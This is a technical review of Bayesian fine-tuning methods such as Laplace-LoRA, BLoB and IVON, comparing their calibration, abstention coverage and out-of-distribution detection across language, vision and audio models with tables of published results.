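Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on six sets of common-sense questions. On one of these, the small version of WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, the model answered 67.4 per cent of the test questions correctly after 5,000 training steps. Its ECE was 31.2 percentage points, so its mean confidence was probably close to 99 per cent. Its NLL was 3.15, whereas assigning each answer a probability of one half would give an NLL of 0.69.

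Fine-tuning adjusted about 6 million parameters, easily enough to fit every training answer. Once the model gets all the training answers right, the loss can fall further only if the gaps between its scores for the possible answers grow. Accuracy on new questions then stops improving while confidence keeps rising, on wrong answers as well as right ones.

In a study of visual question answering, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues found that coverage under strict risk limits deteriorated first during fine-tuning, then coverage under looser limits, and finally accuracy. They therefore stopped training at the epoch with the best average coverage at risks of 1 to 5 per cent. Stopping at the best accuracy or validation loss was often too late.

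More data reduces the problem. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on progressively larger versions of WinoGrande for *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of Bayesian fine-tuning methods that does not include IVON. The Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than ordinary fine-tuning on the small versions, but the scores of all the methods converged as the training set grew.

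### A posterior over the added weights only

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. For a weight matrix W₀, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses

W = W₀ + BA

A W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many as W₀. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. Bayesian versions of LoRA learn a posterior over A and B, or over A alone, and treat W₀ as known.

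This makes the posterior small enough to handle, but it leaves out any uncertainty about the pretrained weights. If B is fixed and A is random, each column of BA is a combination of B's 8 columns, so sampling can move a column of W in only 8 of its 4,096 dimensions. The posterior variance is exactly zero in the other 4,088 because the method assumes W₀ is correct in those directions, not because the data determined them that precisely.

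Sampled adapters can differ in how they change the model to fit the fine-tuning examples, but they all share the pretrained model's features and errors. If the model learned a wrong fact about a drug in pretraining, and no fine-tuning example concerns that drug, every sampled network will probably repeat the error with similar confidence. Agreement between adapters is therefore weak evidence that the whole model is right.

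### Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and IVON-LoRA

Yang and colleagues' Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around the adapter's weights after ordinary fine-tuning. It needs another pass through the training data to estimate the curvature, which it stores in a compressed form that keeps some correlations between weights. To predict, it treats the network as linear in the adapter's weights, which gives a Gaussian over the class scores. This requires derivatives of each class score, which is manageable for four possible answers, but ordinary text generation would need them for every token in the vocabulary, which may be tens of thousands.

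BLoB (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) learns means and variances during fine-tuning with a modified version of Bayes by Backprop. It puts noise only on A. Since A starts with random values, noise in B would perturb the pretrained model from the first step, and Wang and colleagues argue that this would hinder training unless the noise started close to zero. BLoB also varies the noise for each example in a batch, which makes the gradients less noisy.

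IVON-LoRA replaces AdamW with IVON and learns a mean-field Gaussian over both A and B. In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, sampling and the optimiser's update added 2.8 milliseconds to a training step of about 316 milliseconds. The overhead is small because IVON perturbs only the adapter. The first results are for Llama-2 7B on the same six question sets, averaged over three runs, with ten samples for the sampling methods.

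| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 76.1 | 21.8 | 2.24 |
| MC dropout | 76.3 | 20.2 | 2.01 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 75.7 | 7.3 | 0.65 |
| SWA (average of weights late in training) | 77.2 | 13.1 | 0.73 |
| SWAG | 77.2 | 8.1 | 0.60 |
| IVON, mean network | 78.9 | 17.2 | 1.60 |
| IVON, ten samples | 77.8 | 10.6 | 1.11 |

The study's headline result came from the mean network, which had 2.8 points higher accuracy and 4.6 points lower ECE than AdamW. Averaging ten samples improved accuracy less, by 1.7 points, but reduced ECE much more, by 11.2 points.

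IVON had the best accuracy in the comparison but not the best calibration. SWA had lower ECE and NLL than IVON's mean network, and both need only one forward pass. Most of IVON's poor calibration came from the two WinoGrande sets, where its averaged predictions had NLLs of 2.25 and 2.16, about three times the NLL of an even guess. On the other four sets, its averaged predictions were well calibrated or at least far better calibrated than AdamW's. All the scores come from the end of training, which favours methods that resist overfitting over a baseline that could have been stopped earlier.

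*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* repeated the comparison in 2025 on Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model with 3 billion weights, with five runs per method:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean network | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean network | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
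| IVON, ten samples | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

The pattern is similar. IVON is the most accurate, and averaging predictions over samples barely lowers its accuracy, whereas it lowers BLoB's by 1.7 points. BLoB and Laplace-LoRA are better calibrated. On the small WinoGrande set, IVON's averaged predictions had an NLL of 1.04, worse than giving both answers equal probability, compared with 0.67 for BLoB and 0.60 for Laplace-LoRA. The IVON results use a pruning step, described below, that was not applied to the other methods.

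Temperature scaling is the obvious competitor, but neither IVON study includes it in these comparisons. When Yang and colleagues fitted one temperature per dataset on a held-out fifth of the training data, average ECE fell from 18.0 to 6.4 points. Laplace-LoRA, tuned on the same held-out data, reached 4.8. Samplawski and colleagues found temperature scaling competitive with BLoB on science questions, across models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

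They also question whether some of these datasets still test fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning raised their model's accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent, so a complicated Bayesian method could do little more than recalibrate a model that already answered most questions correctly. They advise anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and fit a temperature.

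The Bayesian methods did better when the model had to choose its own training data. Each method started with ten labelled examples of matching a plotted curve to its formula, then repeatedly picked the next ten to label. BLoB and most of the other Bayesian methods reached a lower NLL than ordinary fine-tuning. They chose examples by how much sampled adapters disagreed, which can't be measured by adjusting a temperature.

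### Adjusting the posterior after training

The 2025 extensions to IVON-LoRA use the learned variances without further training. One way is to change λ at test time. Multiplying λ by a factor τ divides every σ by √τ, so τ = 4 halves the weight noise.

*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* tested this on a model trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and evaluated on college-level questions in five subjects from the MMLU exam collection. Setting τ to 5 raised accuracy from 41.8 to 42.9 per cent, while ECE stayed at about 12 points. The mean network's accuracy was 42.4 per cent. Less noise did no harm in this test, but the standard errors for individual subjects are mostly between 0.5 and 2 points, so the test is too small to establish a best value of τ.

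In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, a modest reduction in λ at test time improved calibration and slightly lowered accuracy, but a larger reduction sharply worsened both. Practitioners should therefore use validation data to choose whether to raise or lower λ, and by how much.

The second extension is uncertainty-guided pruning. After training, it sets to zero the 10 per cent of entries in each adapter matrix with the largest posterior variance. These entries have the smallest h, where the loss is flattest, so removing them should change the fit to the training data relatively little. Pruning a small fraction clearly improved calibration, with little loss of accuracy and sometimes a small gain.

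Pruning the same number of entries at random gave lower accuracy and log-likelihood, which is evidence that IVON's variances contain information about which weights matter. A posterior may not be necessary to get this information, because Adam's running squared gradient might identify many of the same entries. It would be easy to compare IVON with that simpler rule.

### Harder questions from other sources

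The OpenBookQA model is also tested for calibration on shifted data. ARC-Challenge is the smaller shift because it also contains school science questions, and MMLU's college questions are the larger one. Laplace-LoRA uses its linearised model here, and the other Bayesian rows use ten samples unless marked otherwise.

| Method | ECE, OpenBookQA (%) | ECE, ARC-Challenge (%) | ECE, MMLU (%) | NLL, MMLU |
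|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 16.3 | 26.6 | 34.2 | 2.16 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 4.6 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 1.37 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 9.3 | 12.0 | 1.29 |
| IVON, mean network | 9.8 | 18.1 | 13.1 | 1.29 |
| IVON | 7.6 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 1.27 |

AdamW's model becomes much more overconfident as the questions get harder. The Bayesian methods reduce this overconfidence, and on MMLU IVON's mean network alone achieves nearly all of the improvement. But they are all still less well calibrated than on familiar questions. Assigning equal probability to the four options would give an NLL of 1.39, so even the best method's NLL on MMLU is only slightly better than that of uniform guessing.

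The older Llama-2 experiments had similar results. Laplace-LoRA reduced ECE on MMLU's law questions from 35.2 to 24.7 points, but the model was still severely overconfident. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, BLoB reduced ECE on college physics from 29.6 to 18.3 points, about the same as the 17.5 points for an ensemble of three ordinary adapters.

Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on questions about medical scans, then added random noise to the test scans while leaving the questions unchanged. Under the heaviest noise, ordinary fine-tuning still gave low-entropy predictions when it was wrong, while BLoB, Laplace-LoRA and two other Bayesian methods gave much less certain predictions. Temperature scaling was again competitive. A higher temperature raises entropy on every input, so high entropy on noisy scans does not by itself show that a method detects the noise.

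None of these tests measured abstention, which depends on how well a model ranks its right answers above its wrong ones.

### Abstaining on visual questions

Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues tested that ranking directly in a study first released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. They fine-tuned ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3 on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs, and also fine-tuned both BEiT-3 models on NLVR2. They trained whole networks instead of adapters, so the posterior also covers the pretrained weights and LoRA's limitation does not apply. IVON and AdamW reached nearly the same accuracy.

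The table shows coverage at 1 per cent risk, as a percentage of the questions. The 64-sample IVON results use the average probability minus the standard deviation. The selector is a small additional network that learns to predict whether the main model's answer is right.

| Method | Passes | VQAv2, ViLT | VQAv2, BEiT-3 base | VQAv2, BEiT-3 large | NLVR2, BEiT-3 base | NLVR2, BEiT-3 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
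| AdamW | 1 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 11.6 | 41.1 |
| IVON, mean network | 1 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 35.4 | 15.6 | 31.1 |
| AdamW, MC dropout | 64 | 16.6 | 20.1 | 34.5 | 16.0 | 44.7 |
| IVON | 64 | 19.7 | 24.7 | 37.1 | 23.4 | 49.2 |
| Three AdamW models | 3 | 12.3 | 23.7 | 37.0 | 26.1 | 53.2 |
| AdamW with selector | 1 | – | 26.5 | 39.5 | – | – |

IVON with 64 samples beats a single AdamW model in every column, by 5 to 12 points. On VQAv2, the mean network provides about 30 per cent of the gain for ViLT, 56 per cent for the smaller BEiT-3 and 65 per cent for the larger one, with no extra computation at test time. The mean network is less dependable on NLVR2. For the larger BEiT-3, the share of questions it answers is 10 points lower than AdamW's, and IVON beats AdamW only with sampling.

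Recalibration can give AdamW part of IVON's gain on VQAv2. Vector scaling raised the larger BEiT-3's coverage from 32.2 to 34.5 per cent with AdamW, and from 37.1 to 37.8 per cent with IVON. Across the three models, it closed roughly 30 per cent of the gap between the optimisers. The remaining gap is harder to explain as a simple difference in calibration.

The last two rows of the table weaken the practical case for IVON. An ensemble of three AdamW models nearly matches it for both BEiT-3 models on VQAv2 and beats it on NLVR2, with three passes per question. The selector does better still on VQAv2. It needs its own training phase and works only for the task it was trained on, but a team with a single fixed task may prefer it to IVON's 64 passes. IVON's advantage is that it provides usable confidence without any training beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

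These coverage figures are slightly optimistic for every method because the threshold is chosen using the test labels. When Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues instead used validation data to set the larger BEiT-3's threshold for a risk of 1 per cent, the error rate on VQAv2's test questions was 1.20 per cent with IVON and 1.23 per cent with AdamW. Both exceed the target, so a system with a strict limit would need a safety margin.

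To test shifted data, they mixed VQAv2 questions with questions from AdVQA, which uses the same kind of photographs but asks more challenging questions. The larger BEiT-3 had trained only on VQAv2. Its coverage at 1 per cent risk fell quickly:

| Share of AdVQA questions (%) | AdamW | IVON, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.2 | 37.3 |
| 10 | 25.4 | 30.2 |
| 33 | 11.0 | 15.8 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
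| 67 | 2.6 | 6.5 |

IVON's coverage stays four or five points above AdamW's throughout. Its relative lead grows because AdamW's coverage is shrinking towards zero, and Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues take this growth as a reason to think IVON may be fundamentally more robust. The steady absolute gap fits a more modest explanation, that IVON starts with better confidence estimates and keeps that advantage as both models get worse. When the two datasets were mixed equally, IVON could answer 25 per cent of the yes-or-no questions but almost none that asked for a number.

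The test also gives both models an advantage that a deployed system wouldn't have. It measures coverage at a given risk using a threshold fitted to each mixture, so the threshold becomes stricter as the questions get harder. A deployed system would keep its old threshold when the mixture changed and would exceed its error limit.

### Abstaining on questions about sound

*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (January 2026) returned to LoRA. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a 3-billion-weight model that accepts audio, on about 8,000 multiple-choice questions about marine mammals, the timing of sounds and everyday scenes. The posterior covered adapters in the language part of the model. The audio encoder stayed fixed, so if it fails to separate two whale calls, no sampled adapter can recover the difference.

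Averaged over the three topics and ten runs, coverage at 1 per cent risk was 19.0 per cent with AdamW, 28.4 per cent with IVON's mean network and 30.8 per cent with eight samples from IVON. At 5 per cent risk, the figures were 46.8, 57.0 and 59.0 per cent. At both limits, the mean network provides about four-fifths of the gain over AdamW that eight samples give. With four samples or fewer, coverage could be lower than with the mean network, so the mean network is probably the better choice when there is little time per question.

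The gain varies a lot by topic. On everyday scenes, by far the largest set, coverage at 1 per cent risk rose from 1.4 to 19.6 per cent, but on questions about timing it rose only from 4.2 to 6.1 per cent. The marine mammal set has about 200 test questions, so a 1 per cent risk limit allows at most two mistakes, and one confident error can change the result considerably. The study did not test on shifted data, and its main comparison did not include temperature scaling or an ensemble.

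### Confidence in generated text

In the multiple-choice experiments, the answer is one token, such as "A" or "B", so the probability of that token is also the model's confidence in its answer. The visual models choose from a fixed list of answers, so their confidence is equally simple to measure. Confidence is harder to measure when a model writes free text, because three quantities that are equal or close for multiple-choice questions diverge.

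A *token probability* is the probability of the next word or word fragment, given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording. If every token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.98, that wording has a probability of only 0.36, even if every sensible alternative expresses the same correct answer.

*Confidence in a whole answer* is the total probability of all the wordings that mean the same thing. A common approximation is to generate many answers and count how many agree. *Uncertainty over weights* is measured by how much the answers differ between sampled networks. Suppose four networks each write eight solutions to an addition problem, and 16 of the 32 solutions give 12 while the other 16 give 15. The count is the same whether every network is evenly split or two networks always answer 12 and the other two always answer 15, but the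 uncertainty comes from the weights only in the second case.

*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* used this kind of voting with a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. The network trained with AdamW and IVON's mean network each generated 32 solutions, while four networks sampled from IVON's posterior generated eight each. The most common number in each set of 32 was the final answer. Accuracy was 66.9 per cent with AdamW, 68.3 with the mean network and 68.7 with the sampled networks. With 64 networks and 512 solutions, the gain grew to 3.7 points, apparently relative to AdamW. Pruning was essential, perhaps because noise in the most uncertain weights can badly damage a sampled network.

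The method, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, chooses the output that is most similar on average to all the others, so it also works when answers cannot match exactly. On a Python programming task, it produced no overall gain for IVON. Some measures of code structure improved slightly, but two general scores were slightly lower than with AdamW.

These generation tests measure the quality of the chosen output, but not whether a 60 per cent majority is right 60 per cent of the time, whether the model should have abstained, or how much of the disagreement came from the weights. The calibration and coverage results above for BLoB, Laplace-LoRA and IVON all concern single tokens or fixed lists of answers, and both the BLoB and audio papers list free-form generation as future work. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues mention one concurrent exception by Daheim and colleagues (2025), who explored selective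 prediction with IVON in generated text.

Weight noise has since also been used in text generation to find better solutions during training, rather than to calibrate confidence in the finished model's answers. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (August 2026) samples several networks from IVON's posterior during reinforcement learning to produce more varied attempts at mathematics problems. The model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt earns the same reward, and more varied attempts make this less common. The best version raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.5 points over the standard method.

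## Detecting inputs outside the training distribution

If a classifier of animals and vehicles receives a photograph of a house number, it should withhold its answer and pass the input to a person. Disagreement among networks sampled from a posterior might help identify such inputs, because training pushes the networks towards the same answers only on inputs that resemble the training examples.

### From undetermined weights to disagreement

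Training data determine some combinations of weights precisely and barely constrain others. Predictions on familiar inputs depend mostly on the well-determined combinations, so networks sampled from the posterior give similar answers. Predictions on an unfamiliar input may also depend on the poorly constrained combinations, in which case the sampled networks should disagree. The system can respond to this disagreement by abstaining or asking for human review.

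This argument is exact for the two-weight linear regression used earlier to check the variance formula. The first weight has a posterior variance of 1/101, and the second, whose input was always zero in training, keeps its prior variance of 1. For a new input (x₁, x₂), the variance of the predictions across sampled models is x₁²/101 + x₂².

| New input (x₁, x₂) | Standard deviation of the sampled predictions |
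|---|---|
| (1, 0), a typical training input | 0.10 |
| (10, 0), far outside the training range | 1.0 |
| (1, 3), with a second input that is no longer zero | 3.0 |

The models disagree three times as much about (1, 3) as about (10, 0), although (10, 0) lies further from the training data. Disagreement therefore measures how much a prediction depends on undetermined weights. This is related to how unfamiliar an input is, but the two measures can rank inputs differently. The size of the disagreement also depends on the modeller's choices, such as the prior variance. With a prior variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the standard deviation at (1, 3) would be 0.31.

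In a neural network, the argument needs several assumptions:

1. Settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well give different answers to the unfamiliar input. This fails if they all rely on a feature that the input happens to share with one of the classes.
2. The learned posterior covers those different settings. A Gaussian around a single solution may miss them, a problem that the next section examines.
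3. The system draws enough samples to reveal the disagreement.
4. The score responds to disagreement more than to ordinary ambiguity. Otherwise, blurred photographs of cats will fill the review queue.
5. Familiar inputs after deployment resemble the data used to set the threshold.
6. The person who reviews a flagged input can do something useful with it.

### When a threshold has a known meaning

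A network's confidence scores are reliable only if it is calibrated on the inputs it receives. Suppose it is calibrated on familiar photographs, but one in ten of the inputs that get a confidence of 0.9 is an image of a house number, which it cannot classify correctly. The accuracy for that group is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Temperature scaling on familiar data cannot prevent this, because those data contain no information about how many house numbers will arrive or how confident the network will be about them.

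A threshold set at a percentile of the scores on held-out familiar inputs doesn't need calibrated scores. If 95 per cent of those inputs pass, the system will flag about 5 per cent of later familiar inputs from the same source. This works for any score, including mutual information, which is not a probability of error. But the percentile sets only the false alarm rate. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the system catches has to be measured by testing, and it can differ for each source of unfamiliar inputs.

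A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a score and the number of posterior samples that the deployed system will use.
2. Compute the score on familiar data that played no part in training or tuning, and set the threshold at the chosen percentile. With 1,000 held-out inputs, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of about 0.7 points. With 200 inputs, it is about 1.5 points.
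3. Measure the share of unfamiliar inputs caught on several sources, some close to the training data and some very different. Keep at least one source aside until the score and threshold are final.
4. Repeat the test with the confidence of the mean network and of an ordinary SGD network, which each take one forward pass.
5. Estimate how many flags the reviewers will receive if unfamiliar inputs are as rare as they are likely to be in practice.
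6. Monitor the share of flagged inputs after deployment. A lasting rise well above 5 per cent suggests that the inputs have changed, even if nobody has labelled them.

Tests need several sources of out-of-distribution inputs because a method that succeeds on one may fail on another. For example, Hein and colleagues' retrained network became much less confident on images of house numbers but no less confident on CIFAR-100.

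### AUROC and the false positive rate

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen familiar input than to a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

The *false positive rate at 95 per cent acceptance* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a threshold set so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass. A lower rate is better. Familiar inputs are the positive class, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the system accepts, not a false alarm in which it flags a familiar one.

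Suppose four familiar images get confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones get 0.92 and 0.55. The familiar image has the higher confidence in six of the eight possible pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, so AUROC is 0.75. The highest threshold that accepts all four familiar images also accepts one of the two unfamiliar ones, so the false positive rate at that threshold is 50 per cent.

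AUROC summarises performance across every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all familiar inputs, while the false positive rate is measured at a single threshold that someone might use in practice. Neither metric depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

### House numbers and flowers

In 2019, Osawa and colleagues listed better uncertainty on out-of-distribution data as one of VOGN's benefits. Shen and colleagues later compared VOGN with IVON by training ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and testing them on SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, and Flowers102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The results are averages over five training runs. BBB stands for Bayes by Backprop.

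| Method | SVHN: false positive rate (%) | SVHN: AUROC | Flowers102: false positive rate (%) | Flowers102: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 20.7 | 0.867 | 22.1 | 0.863 |
| BBB | 24.5 | 0.870 | 22.2 | 0.882 |
| Laplace, last layer | 19.8 | 0.869 | 20.5 | 0.869 |
| MC dropout | 20.7 | 0.880 | 20.3 | 0.878 |
| SWAG | 19.8 | 0.889 | 19.5 | 0.893 |
| VOGN | 17.2 | 0.893 | 18.1 | 0.890 |
| IVON | 17.4 | 0.892 | 17.8 | 0.890 |

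IVON's false positive rate on SVHN is 3.3 points lower than SGD's. This gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance differences between runs. VOGN performs as well as IVON, and SWAG's AUROC is almost the same as IVON's on SVHN and slightly higher on Flowers102. The results favour these Bayesian methods over SGD but give no reason to prefer IVON among them.

The comparison leaves out deep ensembles, which had better accuracy and NLL than a single IVON model on familiar images. It also leaves out IVON's mean network, so it does not show whether sampling produced the improvement. Shen and colleagues plot histograms of the entropy of the averaged prediction, which rises when an image is ambiguous as well as when the sampled networks disagree. For IVON, this entropy was low on most CIFAR-10 images and varied widely on the unfamiliar ones.

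The false positive rates may be wrong. Shen and colleagues also report a *detection error*, the probability of misclassifying an input as familiar or unfamiliar at 95 per cent acceptance. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, IVON's detection error on SVHN should be the average of the 5 per cent of familiar images rejected and the 17.4 per cent false positive rate, or 11.2 per cent, but the reported value is 16.6. Unequal numbers cannot explain the mismatch. On Flowers102, IVON's detection error is 18.1 per cent, higher than both the 5 per cent rejection rate and its false positive rate of 17.8 per cent. Detection error and AUROC still put IVON ahead of SGD on both datasets, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

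### How many flags are real

Even at the reported rates, most flags would be false alarms if unfamiliar inputs were rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and uses a threshold that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass. The table applies the SVHN rates to this example.

| | SGD | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs caught | 79 | 83 |
| Unfamiliar inputs missed | 21 | 17 |
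| False alarms among 9,900 familiar inputs | 495 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are unfamiliar inputs (%) | 13.8 | 14.4 |

IVON catches about three more unfamiliar inputs than SGD (82.6 compared with 79.3 before rounding). With either method, only about one in seven flagged inputs is unfamiliar. If the detection errors are right and the false positive rates are wrong, IVON would catch about 72 and SGD about 67.

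The proportion of flags that are correct depends far more on the share of unfamiliar inputs than on the choice of optimiser. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, IVON would flag 826 of them and raise 450 false alarms, so 65 per cent of its flags would be correct. If only one were unfamiliar, the reviewers would have to sort through about 500 false alarms to find it.

Some false alarms are still worth reviewing. IVON's ResNet-20 is 92.7 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, so it would misclassify about 720 of 9,900 familiar images. The images with the lowest confidence probably include many of these mistakes. Reviewing them to find unfamiliar inputs may add little work for a team that already needs people to check difficult familiar cases, but would waste most of the reviewers' time if unfamiliar inputs are all the team wants to find.

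### An independent test with a different winner

*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* repeated the house-number test with IVON as a baseline for a new optimiser. The optimiser comes from possibility theory, which gives each setting of the weights a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. The best setting has a possibility of 1, and a group of settings has the possibility of its most plausible member instead of the sum over its members.

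The resulting update looks much like Vadam's without the weight noise. It averages the squared batch gradient to estimate h and then takes the step

θ ← θ − α(g + δθ)/(h + δ − ϑ)

where ϑ is a small constant for the curvature of the approximating function. The optimiser trains a single network that needs only one forward pass per prediction, so its detection scores don't come from disagreement between samples.

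The paper tested three pairs of datasets. EMNIST consists of handwritten letters. Each method had three runs, and IVON, MC dropout and SWAG used 64 passes each. These AUROC values are for the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST against EMNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.767 | 0.864 | 0.720 |
| IVON, mean network | 0.787 | 0.830 | 0.702 |
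| IVON, 64 samples | 0.804 | 0.836 | 0.702 |
| MC dropout | 0.821 | 0.847 | 0.718 |
| SWAG | 0.731 | 0.879 | – |
| Possibilistic optimiser | 0.810 | 0.869 | 0.727 |

IVON beats SGD in only one of the three tests. SWAG is best on house numbers but worst on letters, so a method's rank on one pair of datasets is a poor predictor of its rank on another. The possibilistic optimiser, without sampling, matches or beats IVON in every test, which suggests that much of the detection in these tests comes from ordinary confidence.

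Averaging IVON's samples raised AUROC only from 0.830 to 0.836 on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the mean network and the sample average have identical detection scores to three decimal places but different accuracies, so one row may be a copying error. At the end of training, averaging raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.718 to 0.739, still slightly below SGD's 0.744.

The choice of checkpoint can change how the methods rank. On house numbers, the false positive rate at the best validation checkpoint was 25.2 per cent for IVON, 20.7 for SGD and 19.7 for SWAG. At the end of training, the rates were 22.3, 23.1 and 19.7 per cent, respectively. The effect was much larger on Fashion-MNIST, where training to the end raised SGD's rate from 29.7 to 52.0 per cent and lowered IVON's from 24.9 to 23.6. Part of IVON's advantage over SGD may therefore be that training for too long harms it less, and early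 stopping can remove that advantage. These rates have the same mismatch with detection error as Shen and colleagues' results, so they too are safer for ranking methods than for planning.

The test may also have disadvantaged IVON. It used Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, but with batches of 128 instead of 50 and only 90 per cent of the training images, so IVON took about 70,000 steps instead of 200,000. With β₂ = 0.99999, the initial value h₀ still had about half the weight in the final curvature estimate, compared with 14 per cent in the original runs. IVON's final accuracy was 91.0 per cent, 1.7 points below Shen and colleagues' result, while SGD's almost matched theirs. The lower score is weak evidence against a well-tuned IVON, but it shows that the published advantage can disappear after an ordinary change of batch size.

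### The score can matter more than the optimiser

Wang and colleagues compared six measures of epistemic uncertainty, computing each from the same sampled predictions. They averaged the results over six kinds of model, including deep ensembles, MC dropout and older Gaussian variational inference, but not IVON or VOGN.

Two of the measures are mutual information and variance across samples. The *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance from the sampled predictions to the central prediction that minimises this average. The other three measures use the range from the lowest to the highest probability that the samples give each class. The *entropy gap* is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within those ranges. *Maximum mean imprecision* is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes. The *generalised Hartley measure* estimates,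 on a logarithmic scale, how many classes remain plausible given the ranges.

The table shows AUROC for CIFAR-10 models on two unfamiliar datasets and for a ship classifier on ship photographs from other collections.

| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against Fashion-MNIST | Ships from other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Variance | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.866 |
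| Wasserstein distance | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Entropy gap | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.877 |
| Generalised Hartley measure | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.886 |

Replacing mutual information with the generalised Hartley measure requires no retraining and raises AUROC on house numbers by 0.064, more than twice IVON's 0.025 lead over SGD in Shen and colleagues' test. However, the calculation runs over every subset of the classes, of which there are 1,024 for ten classes and about 10³⁰ for 100, so the measure is impractical for large label sets. The Wasserstein distance is more practical and beat mutual information in all three tests.

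The choice of uncertainty score mattered much less for abstention. Wang and colleagues also tested tissue-slide classifiers on images from different scanners, referring the most uncertain cases to an expert. Accuracy averaged over all referral rates was 0.964 with mutual information and 0.968 with the Wasserstein distance. All the scores rank predictions from the same model, so using different scores often leads to many of the same cases being referred.

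All six measures describe epistemic uncertainty, so the study does not show whether the best of them detects unfamiliar inputs better than the confidence of the averaged prediction, which is easier to compute and explain.

Another alternative, a feature-distance detector, does not use class probabilities. It stores the network's internal representations of training inputs and flags any new input whose representation is far from them. It needs one forward pass and works with a network trained by SGD. In the regression example, a simple distance would rank (10, 0) as more unfamiliar than (1, 3), the reverse of the ranking by disagreement. None of these three studies compares posterior sampling with such a detector, so that comparison is worth running before choosing IVON mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs.

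### Corrupted images

A photograph of a cat taken through a dirty lens still has a correct label, so the network doesn't necessarily have to reject it, but it should become less confident as its accuracy falls. Shen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with common distortions at five levels of severity.

All the methods got worse as the images became more severely corrupted. IVON performed best at low severity, but SWAG was clearly better at high severity, where IVON was comparable to the other Bayesian methods and still better than SGD.

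Shen and colleagues do not explain SWAG's advantage. It may arise because SWAG's posterior, unlike IVON's, can represent correlations between weights. Alternatively, SWAG may have been slightly underconfident on clean images. Corruption lowers accuracy, so an underconfident network can become better calibrated as the images deteriorate. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy at each corruption severity would help distinguish these explanations.

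### Epistemic uncertainty while a model learns from its prompt

Unfamiliarity is harder to define for a transformer that learns a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Qchohi and Rossi studied this with synthetic arithmetic in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026). Each task has two hidden numbers, a and b, and the prompt contains examples of x, y and the remainder when ax + by is divided by a fixed number. The model must infer the rule and apply it to a new pair. They trained six-layer transformers on 32 to 512 such tasks and measured mutual information with IVON and a last-layer Laplace approximation.

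With 256 or more training tasks, the models could also solve tasks they had never trained on, at least for familiar pairs of x and y. Mutual information fell sharply at the same point. Low values were appropriate for new tasks that the model could solve, but they would make mutual information a poor way to tell new tasks from old ones, which Qchohi and Rossi did not try to do.

As the number of examples in the prompt increased from 1 to 32, accuracy rose steadily, but mutual information first rose and then fell with both IVON and Laplace. For very short prompts, lower epistemic uncertainty therefore went with lower accuracy. A system that abstained only when mutual information was high could accept the prompts on which the model was least accurate.

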